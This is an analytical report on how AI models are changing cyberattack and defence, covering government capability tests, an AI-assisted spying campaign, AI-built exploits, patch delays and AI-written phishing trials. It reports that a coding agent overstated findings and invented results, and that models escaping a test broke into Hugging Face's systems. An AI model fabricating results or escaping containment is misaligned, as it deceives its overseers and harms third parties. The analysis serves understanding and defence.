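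AISI also tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete unaided, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with an 80% success rate. The figure does not measure a model's speed, since a model may need more or less than eight hours to complete an eight-hour task. By May the measure was close to its limit, because Mythos Preview had succeeded in every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks.

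Exploit writing has improved at least as sharply. In July, the best closed models completed about half the exploits on ExploitBench, and OpenAI has since reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The model is given the flaws to exploit, so the score doesn't measure how well it finds them. The score also doesn't show how long each exploit took.

### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

Because of a setup error, the test is weak evidence about whether the models can break in from outside, though it is good evidence about how they move through a network after entry. AISI meant the models to start with access only to the company's outward-facing machines. A mistake in the network's router settings also let them reach protected internal services directly, but without login credentials. AISI therefore describes their starting point as "assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6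 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The network also had no active defenders. Its machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI investigated alerts, cut off suspicious connections or reset stolen passwords. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that this matters a great deal. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra's average success in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its success at evading detection, the skill an intruder most needs against a watchful security team, was 52%, barely above the older model's 51%.

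Irregular also found that the model could not break into fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict AISI. The two probably mean different things by "hardened". AISI switched off one of Windows' main protections for stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation, and its test machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

AISI also disabled the models' safeguards. A criminal would have to get around those safeguards or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects one during 2027.

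Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The models had no internet connection and no human help, and the network had none of the forgotten old machines that most companies have. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh thinks the test network may have been more secure than many live ones. He warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it can evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Both judgments are reasonable, because many companies have neither a hardened network nor a capable security team.

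### The 2025 spying campaign

Records of real attacks cover less than the tests do, and Anthropic's account of the 2025 spying campaign remains the most detailed. Anthropic detected the campaign that September, and the thirty or so targets were in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The spies left 80 to 90% of the hands-on work to Anthropic's coding agent. That work included looking for weaknesses, exploiting them, collecting passwords, moving through networks, sorting the stolen data and writing reports on the agent's own progress.

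People still made the main decisions. Emaojo mostly omits this in *AI-driven cyberattacks are accelerating. Can humans keep pace?*, writing that an AI tool "reportedly orchestrated the entire attack". Woodward and Rogoyski are more careful, noting that operators stepped in at a few decision points, and that the agent overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work.

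The work that people still do limits how much the attackers gained. If people do 20% of the work they once did, the same team can handle at most five times as many targets, and if they do 10%, at most ten times as many. That is a large increase in capacity, but far smaller than an agent that needs no supervision would allow.

The campaign is therefore best understood as a mass attack. The agent sent thousands of requests, often several per second, but it used mostly ordinary open-source tools, and only a few of its break-in attempts succeeded. Independent analysts thought the new elements were the coordination and the volume. A high rate of requests can even help the defender. The NCSC found in March that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

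### Google's AI-built exploit

On 11 May 2026, the day OpenAI launched Daybreak, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, which adds a second check after the password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The script relied on a flaw that the tool's maker didn't know about, and a group of well-known criminals planned to use the script against many targets.

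Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence was mostly the style of the script, which had many tutorial-style explanatory comments, a severity rating that a model had apparently made up, and a tidy textbook layout. Google did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google based the second claim on the type of mistake. The tool's developer had written in an exception that treated something as trusted when it shouldn't have been. Language models are better at spotting such errors in reasoning than the usual automated scanners, but human researchers find them too. The wording of Google's claim also varies. *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says* (Pan, 2026) quotes Google as having high confidence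 that the criminals "likely leveraged" AI, but Google's post doesn't include the word "likely".

It is unclear how much harm Google prevented. Google told the software's maker, which issued a patch, and wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered its use. Each attack would also have required a stolen username and password, because the exploit worked only with a valid login.

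Google gave no figure for how long any of this took. It expressed confidence only that the criminals had used AI, although Tech Times reported that Google was highly confident AI had reduced the time and specialist knowledge needed. The case is evidence that criminals can get a model to write a zero-day exploit, but it provides little evidence of how quickly they can do so.

In the same post, Google also described work that looks more like machine speed. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published flaws and check exploits for them, building a collection of exploits that Google thought would be impractical to manage without AI. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents, with little human oversight, to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. Google reported no break-in at either. It also found that attackers,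 like other users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting.

### How fast intruders move

Emaojo cites figures from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on how long defenders have between a break-in and the theft of data. The average fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2023 and 30 minutes by 2025.

The last figure, 30 minutes, is hard to believe as an average. If 99 intruders out of 100 stole data instantly and the other took ten days, the average would still be 2.4 hours. An average of 30 minutes would mean almost no intruder in 2025 worked slowly, which doesn't fit spies who stay hidden for weeks. The figure may describe the fastest cases or a projection.

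AI agents also can't explain the fall from nine days to two, which happened by 2023. Woodward and Rogoyski report that until 2025 attackers mostly used language models as assistants, for example to write phishing messages and malware.

The figures also don't show that human intruders are faster than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median was 15.4 hours, because copying the first valuable files an intruder finds is much easier than taking over the best-protected part of a hardened network. For a defender, though, the easy theft may be the more urgent problem. A security team that needs four hours to notice and cut off an intruder would stop even Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, but not a thief who leaves after 30 minutes.

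### Known methods, used more often

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that came out before Mythos Preview, held that AI had so far mostly sped up known methods of attack. After Anthropic announced the model, some skeptics went further. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts their argument that Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security benchmarks. AISI's results also show that Mythos Preview was not unique, since GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos did. But the existence of a second model with the same ability is a reason for more concern.

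The NCSC's annual review for the year to 31 August 2026 supports the view that the methods are old. The agency helped with 337 incidents that year. None of the AI use it observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. At large organizations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a weakness in a remote-access service (listed in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*).

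IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, just after the review's period ended. Organizations in several sectors described attacks in which AI models ran ordinary hacking tools, examined the results and adjusted the next attempt. Some of these attacks took services down or gave the attacker a foothold. The attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the NCSC said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools did nothing an ordinary attacker couldn't do.

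The skeptics were right about the methods, but cheap, persistent attacks are a threat even without new techniques. Many organizations have survived with an unpatched server or a weak password because no attacker got round to them, and these attacks remove that protection. This is close to what Tyagi predicted in May, and there is more evidence for it than for intruders who cross a network in seconds.

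Woodward and Rogoyski make the stronger claim that AI does not yet provide access to organizations whose basic security is sound. The Zero Energy result doesn't test this claim, because the setup error let the models skip the relevant part of the attack. The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against it, since OpenAI's models, escaping from a test with no criminal directing them, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the company's systems. Apart from Google's case in May, the attacks that defenders have publicly tied to AI mostly relied on familiar weaknesses.

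That public record probably misses some cases. Google recognized AI's work largely from a script's comments and layout, and a more careful criminal could have removed those signs. Officials can also blame AI too soon. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which left some services offline for at least a week. The government has not said which tools the attackers used, or whether the AI found the flaw, wrote the exploit, moved through the network or did something more ordinary.

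## The delay between finding a flaw and installing the fix

In most of the attacks that defenders have tied to AI, the weakness was a familiar kind, so someone could in principle have fixed it first. The IMF's case for attackers rests on how long fixing takes. Its post of 7 May argued, in effect:

1. Advanced AI models greatly reduce the time and cost of finding flaws and exploiting them.
2. Patching a flaw can take longer than finding and exploiting it.
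3. Until an institution installs the patch, attackers can use the flaw against it.
4. Banks share software and service providers, so a single flaw can leave many of them open at once.

The IMF concluded that attackers have the advantage. It said the danger was limited for the time being because few people had access to such models and because the closed software that banks use was harder to attack than open-source code. It expected both protections to erode. In its June note, the IMF added that poorer countries often buy specialized banking software from small vendors who are slow to patch it.

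The second step compares two processes that don't always start at the same time. If an attacker finds a flaw first, the defender may not have started work when the attack comes. If the software's maker finds it first and keeps it secret, most attackers learn of it only when the patch comes out, and defenders then only have to install the patch before those attackers can exploit the flaw. Daybreak is supposed to help makers find flaws first. The IMF's argument is therefore weaker before a patch comes out than after, as long as the flaw stays secret until then.

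### The stages of the patch gap

The *patch gap* is the time between finding a flaw and installing its fix on affected systems. AI tools help much more with some parts of this process than with others.

| Stage | What tools such as Daybreak can speed up | What they leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the report | Reproducing the flaw and building an exploit to prove it | Deciding whether it matters and who should fix it |
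| Writing the fix | Most of the work | Review by someone who knows the code |
| Testing | Running the project's tests and retrying the exploit | Trying the patch on setups that only customers have |
| Release | Little | Schedules and coordination with other makers |
| Installation | Little, unless the customer runs its own code | Approval, downtime and finding every affected machine |

A retailer that repairs its own website can release and install the patch in one step, because it controls the servers. Daybreak could shorten nearly the whole delay in that case. A router maker can use the same tool to write a patch in an hour, but may then wait years for some owners to install it.

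### Why AI-found flaws wait for a person

Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and tracks each finding on a public dashboard. For 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals:

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
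| Findings that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 629 |

About five in six candidate flaws have had no outside review, and Anthropic calls this human work the rate-limiting step. A firm has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), the maintainer then asks whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, whether someone has already found the flaw, and whether it falls outside what the project promises to protect. Delay adds to the work because other people keep searching for flaws. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the findings before Anthropic reported them.

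Garrity also counted the entries in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a separate public record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November he counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings. By that record, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws they received, compared with 12% on the dashboard, although both records come from Anthropic and carry the same date. Between Garrity's September and November counts, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208.

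Garrity's conclusion that fixes have stalled fits the ledger but not the dashboard. Even the dashboard's 12% is low, though this may be partly because maintainers have had little time. In September the ledger listed only about 2,300 findings that maintainers had received, so many maintainers may have had just weeks to respond to the rest. Infosecurity Magazine compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the fix rate look far lower, but nobody has checked most of those candidates and some aren't flaws.

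The reports also vary in quality. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 of them and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and six were real but minor. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are true, but according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), this rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainer won't fix as true. More than 3,000 reports went to maintainers without that review. Anthropic's model also tends to overstate severity. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated by September, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

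In May, maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. They had patched 75 of 530 by then, so the average leaves out the 455 still open, some of which probably took much longer. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the lack of patches weird and suspected a problem with the data. The shortage of people to check reports explains much of the lack of patches, but the mismatch between Anthropic's two records suggests he was right to be suspicious.

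Large companies with paid security teams have coped better. Mosk found that Glasswing firms were no slower than before to fix flaws that became public. Projects without such teams can struggle to keep up. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that curl's bug program and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for reports of flaws in open-source software, shut because of the backlog.

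### How a patch shows attackers the flaw

Garrity notes in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic's policy is to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw. The delay gives users time to update, but it only partly hides the flaw, because anyone can study the patch.

One flaw on Anthropic's dashboard was in NSS, the library that Firefox uses for encrypted connections. Two computers opening a connection can exchange optional items called extensions. NSS had room for 22 of them but could end up handling 23, and the extra one spilled into neighboring memory. If the fix simply changes 22 to 23, an attacker who compares the old and new code learns where the mistake was and how to trigger it, without searching the rest of the library.

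With closed software, attackers have to compare the old and new program files, which takes more skill. AI makes both kinds of comparison easier, as in Epoch AI's example of the Firefox fixes. So releasing a patch protects the users who install it promptly but increases the danger to everyone else.

The danger depends on how fast users update. If half of the remaining unpatched systems install the patch every 30 days, the share still exposed after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/30). About 98% of systems are still exposed if an exploit arrives after one day, compared with 50% if it arrives after 30 days. The table adds two groups of users who update faster.

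| Time for half of the remaining systems to update | Exploit arrives after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 98% exposed | 85% | 50% |
| 7 days | 91% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 day | 50% | 0.8% | Practically none |

Users who install updates after seven days instead of 30 are much better protected against a slow attacker, but hardly better protected against one who is ready the next day. Only automatic updates that install within hours would help much against the faster attacker.

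Defenders fare better if exposure is measured as the average number of days a system spends unpatched while an exploit exists. If half of the remaining systems update every 30 days, that average is about 22 days when the exploit takes 30 days to arrive and 42 days when it takes one. If half update every 15 days instead, the average for the one-day exploit falls back to 21. Defenders could therefore offset a thirtyfold speedup in exploit writing by updating twice as fast, provided that attackers must work through their targets slowly. If AI lets attackers hit every target at once, the share of systems exposed on the first day matters more.

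### How fast attackers and defenders are

Attackers often exploit a flaw before its patch is released. Google's security consultancy Mandiant estimated that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, seven days before the patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The average was one day before the patch in 2024 and 63 days after it in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

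The average time from patch to first attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, yet a prompt update would have protected users from nine of the ten. The tenth is what Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is public. Faster installation can't prevent the first attacks with such a flaw, and a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Kutscher describes spies who hid a program called BRICKSTORM on network devices, where it often survived ordinary cleanup. Some of the spies stayed for nearly 400 days.

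VulnCheck's data show more time for patching. Of the 495 flaws that Garrity counted as newly exploited in the first half of 2026, 23% had known attacks on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. For 61%, the first known attack came more than a month after publication, and for 30%, more than a year after. However, the median delay fell from 120 days to 80. If these dates are roughly right, defenders usually had weeks or months to act, though a patch may not have existed for all of that time.

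The IMF's June note used a chart from Zero Day Clock to report that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of disclosure had risen sharply. Garrity found that this share fell between 2025 and early 2026. The two trackers may include different flaws, and both depend on when someone noticed an attack. The IMF also describes the chart as covering the time from discovery to exploitation, but Zero Day Clock counts from public disclosure, so the chart can't show how long software makers took to confirm the flaws and write fixes before then.

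The telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025 (SecurityWeek, 2026). Organizations patched only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% in 2024. Because most of the listed flaws were still open, the median presumably covers only those that organizations finished patching.

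They may have been working just as hard, because Verizon also found that the typical organization had 50% more of these flaws to patch. An organization that patched 38% of 100 flaws in 2024 would have fixed 38. If it patched 26% of 150 the next year, it would have fixed 39. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organizations had reached the limit of their capacity. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) quotes Verizon's comparison of the situation to a treadmill that is speeding up. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied the patching records and sells tools for managing flaws.

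Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's study covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so its data predate both Daybreak and Mythos. In this edition, exploiting flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time as the most common way in. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), the researchers attribute this more to organizations falling behind on patching than to attackers' use of AI.

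### More patches, and what hurrying can break

AI has since increased the number of fixes to install. On 13 October 2026, Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes, more than in all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) attributes the surge to the company's use of AI to find flaws. The monthly count had been 163 in April, 208 in June, 621 in July and 972 in September, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026).

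The total number of fixes overstates the work of installing them, because Microsoft delivers many in one package. Testing is harder to speed up, because the more a package changes, the more it can break. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* reports that September's release caused enough problems that Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch. That gives administrators a reason to wait before installing the next release.

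Whether to test a patch before installing it depends on the flaw. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, a week of testing removes that risk, and an outage costs as much as a break-in. Testing is worthwhile unless the chance of a break-in through the flaw during that week is above 2%. For most of the October flaws, it was probably far lower, since Microsoft knew of attacks on only one, in the Windows Shell. Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies three days to patch that one. Microsoft is trying out "risk cohorts", which group flaws by the kind of system they affect so that customers can see which are urgent. But if an urgent fix comes in the same package as a thousand others, a customer may have to install them all at once.

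In November, a series of outages made the harm from hurried patching a political issue. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) and Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) report the causes given by companies and officials.

| Outage | Stated cause | Stated link to urgent security patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer | None; Microsoft ruled out AI agents but didn't give the fix's purpose |
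| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | A malfunction in its network | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug that affected internal hardware | None from the bank |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | None |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | "Routine maintenance", according to the agency | Yes, from the director of national intelligence |

Officials have specifically linked only the NSA outage to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed it to patches for a flaw that someone had found with AI the month before in PHP, a language that runs many websites. He also blamed the outages more generally on organizations patching and upgrading old systems. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the incidents completely unrelated and said there was no evidence of hostile action. Both can be right, because outages with separate causes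 can become more common when many organizations are changing their systems at the same time.

In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Senator Mark Warner said AI seemed to be playing a role in the recent outages by creating pressure to patch many systems immediately. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, said the outages were statistically unlikely to be pure coincidence. Marlin's claim depends on how many large outages happen in an ordinary week, and on how many smaller ones reporters would normally ignore. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites former officials who made a more defensible claim, that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime if the people doing it aren't careful.

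### Ways to shorten the gap

AI can write patches as well as find flaws. In May, Anthropic reported that its Claude Security product had helped customers make more than 2,100 fixes in three weeks, according to Mynavi News' *AnthropicのAI「Claude Mythos」、1カ月で1万件超の脆弱性発見 修正作業追いつかず* (2026). By then, open-source maintainers had fixed only 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The counts aren't directly comparable, but who owns the code probably explains part of the difference. A company that scans its own code can accept a patch the same day, while a volunteer has to read a stranger's report, decide whether to believe it and take responsibility for the result.

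OpenAI, which reported the flaws in the open-source V8, now also has Daybreak agents that prepare patches. A maintainer who gets a report of a confirmed flaw with a tested patch has less to write, but still has to check that the patch doesn't break something the tests don't cover. Anthropic's latest response to its own backlog is a free scanner, which leaves more work to maintainers because they request the scan and sort through the findings themselves.

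The IMF pointed out that AI can also remove flaws during development. If a programmer fixes a flaw before anyone installs the software, there is no patch gap and no patch for attackers to study. This doesn't help with code already in use, some of which is very old. In its June note, the IMF mentions a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in the OpenBSD operating system.

Developers can also reduce the amount of code that outsiders can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, anyone who connected could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. In the fixed version, people who haven't logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code. One such update protects users against undiscovered flaws in that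 code, so they don't have to install a separate fix for each flaw before attackers exploit it.

The IMF's other reply was that defenders must also work at machine speed. Before a patch arrives, AI can scan for flaws, sort alerts and isolate a machine that an intruder has taken over. Institutions that do this well only have to detect and block an attack faster than it spreads, which may be much easier than patching the flaw before the attack. But the IMF assumes that most institutions can't do this well yet, since it starts from the premise that attackers have the advantage.

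The decisions that carry responsibility will probably be the last ones people hand over to software. Someone has to judge whether a report describes a real danger, approve a change to code that others depend on, and agree to switch off a payment system for an hour. A company could let software make more of these decisions for its own website, where it can undo a bad change in minutes, but doing the same in a hospital would be much riskier.

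### Systems that no tool can patch quickly

A hospital can't restart a ventilator to install a patch while a patient is using it, and the manufacturer may have to show that the patched device still works safely. A chemical plant may be able to stop its control computers only during planned maintenance, perhaps once a year. Even if AI writes a patch in ten minutes instead of the month an engineer might take, the plant would still have to wait for that maintenance to install it.

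Components built into other products add another delay. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that would let an attacker forge certificates and pass off a fake website as a bank's. wolfSSL's developers have patched it, but billions of devices use the library, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Each manufacturer has to put the new version into its own product before owners can install the fix.

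Abandoned software may have nobody to write the patch. Anderson (2026) gives the example of ingress-nginx, which directs web traffic to applications. Its developers retired it in March 2026, and seven weeks later an 18-year-old flaw came to light in code it includes. A flaw in Gogs, a program for hosting code, was made public without a patch 72 days after it was reported, and the maintainers were silent for two months. An AI tool could write a fix for either program, but without an active maintainer, users would have to find that fix and decide whether to trust it.

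Deadlines can't solve this delay. Anderson notes that CISA once ordered federal agencies to deal with a flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product by a date four days before the patch existed. Garrity mentions that CISA has issued a separate directive on reducing the risk from network devices whose makers no longer support them. An owner who can't get a patch can still disconnect the device, restrict access to it or replace it.

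## Whether humans are the weakest link

A company that installs every patch on time can still lose its data if an attacker talks an employee into giving away a password. In its May article, NDTV wrote that the weakest link may be humans, not technology. That could mean three things:

- People can be deceived. An accountant pays a false invoice because the request seems to come from the chief executive.
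- People are too slow. An intruder copies the files before anyone on the security team has read the alert.
- People make the mistakes that create flaws. A programmer forgets to check the length of a list, or an administrator leaves a database open to the internet.

If humans are the weakest link because programmers make mistakes, that is an argument for Daybreak, which exists to find and fix those mistakes. If the problem is that people respond too slowly, that is a reason to automate the response, and the IMF's June note warned about attack and defense at a pace that people can't match. But a slow response mostly gives more time to attackers who already have a way in. Deception is the only one of these three weaknesses that gives attackers a way in that better code can't close, because even a login page with no flaws accepts a password that someone was tricked into revealing.

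NDTV seems to have meant deception, since it then described attackers who copy a boss's voice or writing style. But it cited this imitation as a reason to doubt security software that looks for unusual behavior, such as a strange login. Fooling an employee is a different problem from fooling that software, and an attacker may be good at only one.

### Varian's city wall

The phrase "weakest link" has an exact meaning in economics. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian modeled a system whose safety depends on several people. Each person chooses an effort *x*, which costs *c* per unit, and gains *v* if the system holds. The chance that it holds is *P*(*F*), where *F* combines everyone's efforts, so each person's expected payoff is *P*(*F*) × *v* − *c* × *x*. Varian compared three cases, which differ only in how *F* combines the efforts.

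| Case | *F* | As a city wall | Whose effort decides, if each person chooses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of the efforts | Everyone strengthens the same wall | The person with the most to gain relative to cost; the rest do nothing |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | The enemy climbs over at the lowest point | The person with the least to gain relative to cost |
| Best shot | The largest effort | There are several walls and only the highest matters | The person with the most to gain relative to cost |

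The weakest link in this model is the person who finds being careful most burdensome relative to its benefit to them, not someone stupid or lazy. When that burden varies between people, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very burdensome.

Finding flaws is close to the best-shot case, because one researcher's discovery can protect everyone who installs the fix, however little others searched. Deception is a weakest-link problem when any employee's account gives access to all the company's systems and data, but the company decides what each account can access.

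Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 1% chance of giving away a password this year. If any one account can open all the customer records, the company has a 0.004% chance of keeping them safe. Training that halves the error rate raises that chance to only 0.7%. If each account can instead open only a thousandth of the records, the company can expect to lose 1% of them with equally careless employees, and the same training cuts the expected loss to 0.5%.

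In a strict weakest-link system, effort spent on anything but the weakest link is wasted. If employees were the weakest link in Varian's sense, Daybreak would not make a company any more secure until its employees became more careful.

### How many breaches start with deception

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is the usual source for the claim that people cause most breaches. It covers more than 22,000 breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents where data was confirmed to have been disclosed to someone unauthorized. People played an unintentional part in 62% of them, up from 60% the year before. Verizon considers that change too small to analyze.

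That 62% includes much more than deception. DomainTools reproduces Verizon's breakdown from the 2025 edition. Abuse of passwords and other credentials appeared in 32% of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14% and interaction with malicious software in 7%. The categories overlap. A thief who uses a password from an old leak may never have fooled its owner, and an employee can expose documents by leaving them in an airplane seat pocket, with no attacker involved.

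The first step in each breach gives a better idea of how attackers get in. Verizon leaves out errors and insider misuse here.

| First known step | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw | 31% |
| Phishing, a message that tricks the recipient into acting | 16% |
| Using stolen credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting, a made-up story that the attacker keeps up in conversation | 6% |

About 22% of these breaches therefore started with deception, fewer than started with exploited flaws. This is consistent with the 62%, because an intruder who gets in through a flaw may later use a stolen password. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches.

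So people are not the weakest link everywhere. They may still be at a particular company, since the figures combine organizations in 145 countries, some with unpatched servers and others with help desk staff whom attackers can fool. But a tool that fixes software flaws addresses the most common way attackers get in.

Verizon also looked for signs that AI had made deception more effective, using Anthropic's records of 793 attackers who misused Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques for getting in that they sought help with, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploiting flaws. Yet phishing started 16% of breaches in both years, so Verizon suspects that AI hasn't raised the success rate against organizations. This evidence is weak because the number of phishing breaches could have grown while their share stayed the same, and the counts aren't comparable because Verizon added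 new data contributors. The breach data also end in October 2025 and exclude fraud against private individuals.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes over the year. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. Given an email address, their software searched the web, read the first five results, wrote a profile of the person and composed an email to match. The language models ran entirely on the researchers' own machines, so no AI company could have refused the requests or closed the account.

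About 10.0% of recipients clicked the link in these emails, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing. The gap was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic emails, which suggests that the gain came from the personal details rather than better prose. Emails that people personalized by hand had an even higher click rate, 24.2%.

In an earlier trial, the models did as well as people at spear phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 volunteers to four groups.

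| Email | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 3.9% clicked | 12% clicked |
| Personalized by AI | 10.0% | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking | Not tested | 56% |
| Written by people for their targets | 24.2% | 54% |

The volunteers had told the researchers their field of study and were expecting marketing emails, which probably explains much of the higher rate. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, offering research jobs to students of any subject, while the AI wrote to each person about their own work. With only about 25 people in each group, the true difference between AI and expert could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. The larger trial is better evidence that skilled people still write more convincing emails than AI, though it used models that an attacker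 could run locally, not the best available.

But AI is far cheaper. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write to each target by hand, or about 2.3 hours per click at a 24.2% click rate. The automated emails in the university trial cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. In a version of Varian's model that includes an attacker, the attacker gives up if their ratio of cost to gain is higher than the defender's, and few attackers will give up at 30 cents a click.

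How much the better emails matter depends on how many people receive them. If recipients decide independently, the click rates from Czybik and colleagues give these chances of at least one click:

| Recipients | Generic | Personalized by AI | Personalized by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 41% | 75% |
| 20 | 55% | 88% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 98% | Practically certain | Practically certain |

An attacker who only needs to fool one employee of a large company, no matter which, hardly needs AI, because ordinary phishing already gets someone to click. Personalization matters more against a small group, such as the five people who can approve a payment. Even after clicking, the victim usually has to type a password or open a file before the attacker can break in.

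Recipients' decisions aren't really independent, because one who reports the email can protect the others. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) found a hint that personalization weakens this protection. The study showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails containing up to four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace to a coworker and a shared project. With each level, the odds that a worker would open the link rose by 28%. Among those who wouldn't open it, fewer chose to report the email and more chose to delete it as the detail increased. The workers knew the emails were fake, so these are stated intentions. Wrong or vague details made workers more suspicious, which limits what an attacker can gain from a sloppy profile.

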